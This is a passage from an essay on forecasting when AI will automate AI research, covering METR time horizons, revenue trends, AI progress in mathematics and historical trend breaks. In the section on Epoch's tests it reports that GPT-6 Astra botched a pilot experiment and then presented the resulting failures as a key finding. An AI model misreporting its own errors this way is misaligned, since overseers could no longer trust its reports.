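Most of the simple extrapolations behind the new forecast gave dates in the second half of 2027, including one that continued the recent growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. Another, based on the uplift that staff reported, gave mid-2028. The team also went back to the model that had just failed and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When the team also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the median became later.

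Keeping only the runs that match new evidence is a standard way to update a model. It is risky here because the surviving runs came from the model's extreme tail, and the team had not worked out why the model was wrong. If a faulty assumption produced the surprise, the surviving runs rely on the same assumption.

Karthik Tadepalli raised a different doubt in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but then noticed that METR had not ruled out that the acceleration came partly from Anthropic using more computing power for experiments. A company should give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive, so he expected the extra computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labor. He also tested the self-reported figures. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic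 should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to similar questions implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that many people were only now reacting to what the AI companies had been saying for months.

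### Learning or a lack of grip

Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a good forecaster's changes shouldn't be predictable. If a forecaster expects to favor an earlier date next month, they should favor it today. The AI Futures team has moved its dates both earlier and later, which is reassuring. Cotra's errors have been more one-sided. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts she had made in January for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative.

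Another warning sign is a forecast that moves too much. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *p* that an event will happen by a fixed date, and updates it correctly until the answer is known. The squares of all the changes should then add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If the forecast goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and on to 80%, the squares already add up to 0.27 before the answer is known. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is reacting to noise.

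The AI Futures team publishes its probabilities with each update, so anyone could run this test on a fixed question such as automated coding before 2029. The test would be fairer if the headline milestone had stayed the same, but it has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to a superhuman researcher. Since August, the forecasters have also assumed that development goes as fast as technology allows, which some of them hadn't done before.

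The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their size. The team changed its forecast in December 2025 because it had rebuilt the model, and in April partly because it had changed its mind about what an automated coder needs. In November it was responding to evidence about the world, but its model had given that evidence only a 4% chance. One such surprise proves little when a team makes many predictions, since at least one is more likely than not among twenty independent predictions. But this one concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which is what the model is meant to predict.

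Forecasters have learned a good deal about rates, such as the growth of effective compute, whose estimates they can check against measurements and correct within a few years. They know much less about how much ability each milestone requires and how strongly AI contributes to its own progress. No one can measure the required ability before the milestone arrives, and the best evidence on AI's contribution is only a few months old. More data may not narrow the range of possible dates soon. An author at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of results should reduce their uncertainty on average but could easily increase it, especially if progress slowed and the dates spread further into the future.

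Lifland's practice is a sensible response. The old model's output for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he put his median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate. He made the adjustment by instinct, and the November evidence moved him back toward the model's date, but adjusting at least kept him from treating the spread of a model's results as all of his uncertainty. Not every forecaster's instincts are steady enough for this. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who had compared his dates with the team's looked again, found that he had misdescribed his own opinion, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

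### Forecasts without dates

One of Alexander's readers questioned whether dates are worth the effort. The reader preferred predicting new types of phenomena to assigning probabilities to ones people have already described, and thought that inventing the concept of AGI had been more useful than nearly any estimate of when it would arrive. In the centuries before the industrial revolution, people would have gained little from guessing its year, but more from working out what it would look like and which industries would change first, because that knowledge would still have been useful when it came.

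A market analyst made a similar choice in 2015, when their employer wanted to know how much carbon fiber the car industry would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied more than a thousandfold, so the analyst reported this and offered a chart of possible developments, with advice on how to respond to each.

This is the best argument for the weak inside view as a planning tool. A laboratory that expects AI to take over part of AI research can start measuring how much of that work AI does, even without a date for the change. Much of what has lasted from the models that gave dates is also qualitative. Forecasters still use Cotra's idea of classifying tasks by length, though they gave up her median forecast long ago. The early 2026 chapter of AI 2027, "Coding Automation", matched events well, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government gathers the country's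 AI projects into one effort, did not.

But what to prepare for first, and how much to give up for it, depend on timing. A country that expects superhuman AI researchers next year has reason to make sacrifices that would be foolish if those researchers were thirty years away. A planner who refuses to consider dates will usually end up assuming that the present situation will last, which is also a forecast about timing. Alexander makes this point against critics who treated the flaws in Cotra's model as a reason to relax, since the model's date turned out to be too late rather than too early.

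Mowshowitz advises having plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. This requires only a rough range of years and some idea of what would change it, which the causal models can supply. Anyone who uses the models' medians to choose between 2027 and 2029 is relying on inputs that the modelers changed three times in a year.

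## Whether AI trends will hold when AI does the research

In 2008 people mostly cited the outside view as a reason for caution in forecasting AI. Hanson's growth modes implied an enormous change eventually, but he also used past cases to doubt that one project could take over the world, and later to put human-level AI a century or more away. Nobody then had a good measure of AI's general ability from which to extrapolate a trend. By 2026 there were several, and most had been rising exponentially. A forecaster who distrusts causal stories and extends these trends now gets early dates for transformative AI. Much of the case for later dates rests on reasons why the trends should slow.

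### METR's time horizons

METR produces the most closely watched of these curves. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people took. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the fitted curve gives an agent an even chance of success.

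In the simplest version, an agent with a horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 2.4 hours. The hours measure the difficulty of the task for a person. The agent itself may finish much faster.

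Extending the curve means choosing how much of the past to use. When Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts in January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. She later calculated what the trend over different past periods implied for the end of the year.

| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 onward | 4 months | 43 hours |
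| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. In February METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (it first reported 14.5, then corrected an error). In March Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours and concluded that she would have done better to use only the most recent year of data.

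METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would be able to finish tasks that take a working month about seven months after GPT-6 Astra, and tasks that take a working year about 20 months after it.

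### Weaknesses in the measurements

The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of a milestone by about four months at the present pace. The doubling time could also be biased if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

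Hours of human work are also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This criticism therefore applies most to the older part of the curve, which the models of 2026 passed long ago.

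The time horizons of the most capable models are hard to measure because there are too few hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. The set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and people had been timed on only five of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

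Cotra suspects that the concept of a time horizon breaks down for very long tasks. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people taking a page each could do it in about a minute. Most projects that take months are also collections of smaller jobs. If AI agents can divide a project among themselves and keep good records, an AI that manages two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any size, and its horizon would rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability. She expects this to work only partly, since planning how to divide a six-month project may take two months.

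The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the horizon for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. His estimate in March 2026 was between a month and several years, around 20 times METR's figure, though he had expected it to be only about four times as long. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than METR's. METR's own update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

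### Revenue

Revenue avoids some of these difficulties because customers rather than researchers decide which tasks count. A commenter on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) collected the figures as of May. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 200 to 300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%. Anthropic's then tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year. The growth rate of fast-growing software companies usually drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The commenter expected Anthropic's growth to slow too, perhaps within months, but from a rate with no real precedent at that size.

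Even if growth slows in the usual way, outcomes could differ widely. Suppose Anthropic's revenue starts out growing 200% a quarter. If the growth rate falls by a third with each doubling of revenue, then after three doublings it is 59% a quarter, enough to multiply revenue by about six in a year. If it falls by half each time, it is 25% a quarter, enough to multiply revenue by only 2.4.

### Who has to explain the trend

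Schubert argued in May 2026 that, given these trends, people who predict very long timelines were now the ones speculating. Skeptics used to object that short timelines rested on hunches and long chains of argument, and they asked for clear empirical trends instead. He thought this had been a fair objection even to Cotra's biological anchors, which used real data but relied on a doubtful comparison with the brain. Extrapolating METR's measurements takes fewer assumptions, and extrapolating revenue takes fewer still. Very long timelines would now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so he placed the burden of proof on those who predict such a slowdown.

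Schubert also had to address expert surveys that supported the opposite conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would outperform the best people at research, coding and leadership. They still expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert gave this less weight than the trends because he doubted that the economists had thought much about the question. Yarrow Bouchard, who replied in the comments, didn't rely on surveys either, because rewording one question had changed the answers by a factor of 750,000.

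Bouchard objected mainly to extrapolation itself. If you extrapolate the speed of an accelerating car, it will eventually pass the speed of light. Investors don't buy a stock just because its price has risen for three years. Revenue can grow because of a bubble, or because narrow products make a lot of money without ever leading to AGI, and the chart can't show which. Bouchard called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism" and cited the physicist David Deutsch, who says that offering a trend without explaining its cause amounts to saying that a wizard did it.

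Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's curve, though the comparison is an inference, since neither Schubert nor Bouchard mentions him. Yudkowsky objected only to extending a trend after the process behind it had changed. Bouchard's rule would exclude far more, including reference class forecasting, which corrects the budget of a tram line without explaining why earlier lines overran, and Fox's record of other textbook teams, which was useful before anyone had explained their delays.

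It is also easier to see why a trend might not last in Bouchard's examples than in AI. People know what limits a car's speed. Stock prices are hard to extrapolate because traders act on any pattern they notice, which tends to remove it. Nothing similar happens to the length of task a model can complete. But Bouchard is right about the distant future. If a trend has a 15% chance of breaking each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting two more years but only a 20% chance of lasting ten. Schubert's trends would then be good evidence about 2028 and poor evidence about 2036, and neither side would bear the whole burden of proof.

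Bouchard went further and treated METR's graph as debunked, citing a critic who thought it shouldn't change people's views at all. That is too strong. Another commenter pointed out that other groups had found doubling times of about four months using different tasks and different human testers, and ErnestScribbler's later analysis also supports the doubling time. But the graph can't show how far the same growth extends to work that is hard to check.

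### Erdil's slower extrapolation

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, writing in 2025, was willing to extrapolate but denied that the trends implied early dates. He asked which trend people meant, since extending the trend in labor's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. He preferred to extend the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to the level at which AI would be doing all the work that people can do remotely. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he put the worldwide figure at around $20 trillion. If Nvidia's growth continued, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

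But he expected the growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since. In the forecast he thought most plausible, growth falls by about 30% with each doubling. The next table simplifies his calculation, assuming that the first doubling takes one year and about seven doublings remain. The last column shows how long it would take if only five remained.

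| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion with seven doublings to go | Years to $20 trillion with five to go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 26 | 12 |
| 50% | 127 | 31 |

The wait depends far more on the slowdown than on the present growth rate, and nobody can measure the slowdown before it happens. Erdil's second reason for expecting a slowdown was that Nvidia's annualized revenue had lately been rising by a constant $20 billion each quarter, which is linear growth. Continuing that line would give a wait of centuries, which he thought clearly too pessimistic, so he settled on a forecast between the two. Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they earn from it, so a bubble could also make it grow quickly.

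Erdil also argued that AI was losing its advantage in speed and cost as it took on more complicated work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated their advantage at less than tenfold on the kind of research tasks OpenAI's Deep Research agent performs. He therefore guessed that AI would need about as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced, which the world could afford in roughly 20 years. This was his median estimate for automating all remote work, and he gave a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. The guess relies on the same comparison with the brain as Cotra's model, so Yudkowsky's objection that AI and brains use resources differently applies here too. The evidence that AI's advantage shrinks is better than the evidence for the brain comparison, and it is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume AI can do a task cheaply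 as soon as it can do it at all.

Erdil knew that everything would change if AI could speed up its own development without waiting for more chips. But he saw only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. AI researchers need not only ideas but also chips to run experiments.

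### Mathematics after its producers changed

In 2008, Yudkowsky couldn't find a test in which the causes of a long trend change. Mathematics in 2026 comes close to being one, though this is an inference that the researchers who counted the results have not drawn.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved between 1992 and 2025. That is an average of less than one a year, so a forecaster using the base rate would have expected about half a problem in six months, or two by assuming that the best year would repeat itself. The actual number was at least 70 times the average rate.

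People produced the earlier results, but most of the new ones came from AI. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) dates the first historically significant proof by an AI model to 20 May, when OpenAI announced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about points exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. On 20 November an Anthropic employee used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

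So a trend that had held for more than 30 years was useless once something else was doing the work. The weak inside view would have suggested the direction of the change but not its size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would make research ten times faster, which was far too low for the most-discussed problems in mathematics.

But the case is weaker evidence against extrapolation than it appears, because someone who had followed AI's own progress would have had plenty of warning. Models that had recently struggled to multiply numbers reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. The forecaster had to extrapolate AI's ability rather than the number of solved problems, and needed a causal story to see that AI's ability would soon determine how many problems were solved.

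The new pace can't last on this list either, because at 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in about 13 months. AI may also have started with the problems that suited it best, leaving harder ones. Extrapolating from the second half of 2026 could therefore be as wrong as extrapolating from the period before it.

Mathematics differs from AI research in several ways that probably made the jump larger. Computers can check formal proofs, so developers can train models on mathematics by rewarding success, and can discard wrong answers afterward. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, and very roughly estimates that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that success rate, each success takes about 11 attempts. If an attempt costs $1,000, a success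 costs $11,000, which is trivial for a famous theorem. But if each attempt is an experimental training run costing $1 million, a success costs $11 million, and the low success rate becomes a serious obstacle.

Mathematics also needs little equipment, as Yudkowsky had noted, and its best problems have exact statements that people wrote decades ago. Models are also uneven across fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model holds the record on a combined index of mathematical tests but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Solving a problem also doesn't guarantee a practical use for the solution. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

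Most of AI's results in mathematics needed more than searching. djbinder found that counterexamples, which a computer can look for by trying many candidates, made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. The rest needed general arguments, some with ideas that nobody had applied to the problem before. These results weaken the claim that AI can't produce new ideas, but they don't show how well it can choose among ideas that take a lot of resources to test.

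### How much AI can contribute to AI research

That choice is the weak point Greenblatt describes. In early 2026 he roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%. This change implies that he considered the new evidence a bit more than twice as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. The evidence included his own trials with AI agents. On two very large software projects, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a difficult piece of AI research that was also easy to check, they did between a few days and a little over a week of useful work.

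The difference came largely from what Greenblatt calls taste, which covers finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and noticing when a result is poor. In software, an agent can write tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. Most AI research doesn't allow this, because the experiments are expensive or somebody has to interpret the results. Redwood Research also described taste as improving substantially more slowly than other abilities. Greenblatt still revised his dates, partly because he thought much progress comes from fairly uninspired work, which fast engineers without much taste could do.

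In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters told her this was rather high, but by March it again seemed about right to her. She still thought full automation unlikely, but she could no longer find a "solid trend" that ruled it out. As recently as November 2025, when the best horizon was two hours, a colleague had argued from the horizon trend that automation could not be close, but by March the trend no longer supported that argument.

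Epoch AI's tests of real work are less encouraging. Epoch had AI attempt tasks its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task.

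This is good evidence that AI couldn't yet replace such researchers, but weaker evidence about how long that will remain true. The best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, when Anthropic's newer model was tested, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. A strict standard can also hide progress until late. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 2% of the time. With a 98% chance, it does so two thirds of the time. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI had become good enough to do it.

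Scores on a harder benchmark are also low but have risen quickly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from fields including chip design and AI that improves AI. The highest score rose from 12% when the benchmark was released at the start of November to 19.3% by the end of the month. Safety filters lower a few of the scores by blocking some answers in biology and cybersecurity.

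### Which way the trends should bend

Human researchers and rising investment produced all these trends. AI is now taking over part of the researchers' work, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before suggests that the effect may already be large. Since the causes of the trends are changing, by Yudkowsky's rule a forecaster should check whether one direction has much more support than the other, rather than just extending the curves.

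Progress may speed up because AI adds labor to research much more cheaply than hiring does, and because better products bring in money for more chips. But Greenblatt expects the growth of computing power to start slowing within about three years, because chip factories can't keep up or because investors balk at ever larger sums. He saw early signs of a shortage in memory chips. Power stations and grid connections also take years to build, and investors will probably keep paying for the expansion only if AI companies' revenue keeps growing fast.

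A simple formula from economics shows how these forces combine. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to

LᵃC¹⁻ᵃ,

where *L* is research labor from people and AI, *C* is computing power for experiments, and *a* is the importance of labor. The table is an illustration, not an estimate. It compares the pace with what it would have been if both had continued on their old trends.

| Labor, compared with its old trend | Computing power, compared with its old trend | Pace if *a* = 0.5 | Pace if *a* = 0.3 |
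|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | On trend | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | Half | 1.4 times | 0.9 times |
| 4 times | A quarter | Unchanged | 0.6 times |
| 10 times | A quarter | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |

As long as computing power stays on trend, extra labor speeds up research for any value of *a* above zero. If computing power falls behind, whether research speeds up or slows down depends on numbers that nobody knows. The formula may even overstate what labor can do, since it implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips, which Erdil doubts.

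Measurements so far haven't settled whether the trend will hold. Cotra estimates that the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months during 2025, and Faisal's latest estimate is 3.6 months. AI took on much more of the research between the two, yet the curve did not become noticeably steeper. Harder problems may have offset the extra effort, as apparently happened for decades with computer chips. METR's curve also covers only public models, so it might not yet show a recent acceleration inside the companies. The doubling time had earlier fallen from seven months to about four, but that change began in 2024, before AI did much of the research, so it is not evidence that AI sped research up. Training on tasks with checkable answers probably explains a good part of the change.

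Support is therefore very strong for the claim that AI research will go faster with AI's help than without it. This holds even under Erdil's assumptions, since chip shortages limit how much AI can help but don't make it slow research down. Support is weaker, but still fairly strong, for the claim that the trends will continue at about their present pace or faster through 2027. The time horizon has kept doubling about every three and a half months since early 2025, and nobody has identified a technical barrier that would stop progress so soon, though a financial crisis or a deliberate pause could still stop it.

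For the years after about 2028, the evidence doesn't strongly favor one forecast. If AI acquires good research taste before growth in computing power slows, it may find ways to get far more from each chip, and progress could speed up greatly. If the slowdown comes first, the same kind of AI might only keep the old trends going, or not quite manage that. The weak inside view doesn't supply dates for either event, so by Yudkowsky's rule, a forecaster should decline to say whether progress will speed up or slow down in the 2030s.

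## How the two methods' forecasts have fared

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether trends or causal arguments forecast better when the two conflict. Nobody seems to have answered that question, but AI Impacts has studied how often trends in technology break. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs.

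### How often trends break

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old pace. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800 units, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the old pace, so the record came 95 years early. They called a jump large if it came at least 100 years early, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation.

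They found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, such as the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 5% chance of such a jump in any 50 years.

The group started from about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, and deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The yearly rate of jumps could still be too low for modern technology, because some of the trends include thousands of years with few records.

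The size of a jump also depends on which curve the forecaster extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that seemed to fit the growth of British warships better.

Neither of the study's two measures of AI showed a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

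These findings favor extending a trend when the forecaster knows nothing else. They don't answer Yudkowsky's question, because the researchers counted breaks without separating trends whose causes had changed from those whose causes had not. Grace's accounts of individual breaks are more helpful for that question.

In 1919 the record speed for crossing the Atlantic roughly quadrupled, although aircraft had not suddenly improved. They had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't fly far enough to compete with ships. Once they could cover about 1,600 miles without landing, the record reflected years of gains in speed all at once. The record jumped again in 1957 with long-range missiles. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, far faster than any plane of the time. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted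 this jump. That forecaster would have needed both a trend in rockets and a causal reason to expect rockets to replace planes. But she worked this out afterward, and doesn't name anyone who predicted it.

The history of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, shows that forecasts based on causal models can fail. Physicists took a Nobel Prize-winning theory from 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the previous trend in record temperatures. A forecaster extending that trend would also have missed the jump, but would have expected the record to pass 30 kelvin eventually.

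### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for the case Yudkowsky wanted. Over about a thousand years, the most powerful explosives went from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That added 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress.

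In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, warned the British government in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a uranium bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the center of a big city. A typical bomb of the war weighed 500 pounds (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*), so Frisch and Peierls were predicting a leap of several thousandfold in explosive power.

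They started from the fact that a uranium nucleus releases about 2.3 neutrons when it splits, and these can split further nuclei. In ordinary uranium this chain reaction dies out, because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Other physicists had tried adding water to slow the neutrons and so reduce this loss. But a reaction with slow neutrons would take so long to build up that a bomb would blow itself apart after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

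Frisch and Peierls saw that the arguments that had seemed to rule out a bomb didn't apply to pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. A bomb made from it would use fast neutrons, which would multiply about 25,000 times faster than in a reaction using slow neutrons, so most of the energy could come out before the metal flew apart.

Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was possible but wrong about how much uranium it needed. They estimated the critical mass, the smallest lump that can sustain the reaction, at about 600 grams. Reed gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms. Much of the error came from their value for the chance that a neutron splits a nucleus, which was about three times too high. The critical radius is inversely proportional to that chance, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so this mistake alone made their estimate of the mass about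 30 times too small. The plant they sketched, which would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, would have taken 460 days to produce the true critical mass instead of six.

The memorandum shows that causal reasoning can predict a break that no trend suggests. It offers less support for the weak inside view, because most of its argument rested on physics that experiments had already established. That makes it closer to Yudkowsky's strong inside view. It also used the kind of well-tested concepts that Hanson asks for, whereas nobody has a theory of intelligence nearly as good as that physics.

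Causal reasoning had also led to the wrong conclusion about nuclear weapons a few years before their use. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally didn't think the weapons were possible at that point. A forecaster who had asked them might have found lopsided support for the wrong answer.

Forecasters tracking explosive power per dollar might not have noticed a break in the trend. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the equivalent explosive power from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but there was no clear gain. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement.

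### The forecasts of 2008

Several of the forecasts in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint are now specific enough to score, at least provisionally.

| Forecast | What it rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation will come before hand-coded AI (Hanson) | Trend projections and the opinions of AI researchers | Looks wrong |
| Designed AI will come first (Yudkowsky) | His own view of AI research | Nearer the truth, but not in the form he expected |
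| Many firms will share in the progress (Hanson) | Economic research on innovation | Partly right: several leaders, but not many |
| One AI will suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful: under 1% (Hanson), over 10% (Yudkowsky) | Economic concepts (Hanson); a causal argument about self-improvement (Yudkowsky) | Has not happened, still possible |

Hanson named two feasible routes to machine intelligence. People could program it directly, using a few big insights and many small ones, or they could copy real human brains. He projected that copying would take two to six decades, until sometime between 2028 and 2068. Most older AI researchers thought direct programming was many decades from success, so he guessed copying would succeed first.

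The first of Hanson's dates for brain emulation is still two years away, so emulation isn't late. But other kinds of AI already finish software tasks that take a person a week, while no emulated human brain does any work. Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for favoring designed AI, since Hanson described their disagreement on this point as modest.

Neither man's forecast included the very large neural networks that companies went on to train on data. These networks are neither copies of a brain nor hand-coded in Hanson's sense. Engineers design the network and its training, but they don't write the rules for translating a sentence or proving a theorem. The network learns to do these things from examples, many of them written by people.

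Training the leading models takes so much computing power that only very well-funded projects can do it, and outsiders can see the data centers. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about small teams with a brilliant program and an ordinary budget, and such teams have so far been unable to compete.

Hanson expected rivals to stay close because they could copy one another and use the same standards. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved the same five problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI led on mathematical tests and Anthropic on software. This supports Hanson's view that no single project would pull far ahead, but he had in mind a broad community of builders, and the leaders are a handful of very large companies. One company could still pull ahead if AI speeds up its research much more than its rivals' research.

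The absence of a sudden takeover so far is very weak evidence for Hanson's forecast over Yudkowsky's. If each man had spread his probability evenly over a century, Yudkowsky's 10% would have included a 1.8% chance of a takeover by the end of 2026, and Hanson's 1% would have included a 0.18% chance. Both would have been at least 98% confident of seeing no takeover by now, so its absence shifts the odds toward Hanson by less than 2%.

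The "without warning" part of the forecast has fared worse. AI has gone from weak to impressive over several years, in products that more and more people use. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving itself, which hasn't been tested, but anyone who expected no visible progress before that point was wrong.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

In his 2025 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed testing whether AI was having a very large effect by watching for noticeable changes in economic growth or workforce participation.

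The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate, it would double in about 16 years. In Hanson's preferred growth model, world output eventually doubles every six years, which requires annual growth of about 12%.

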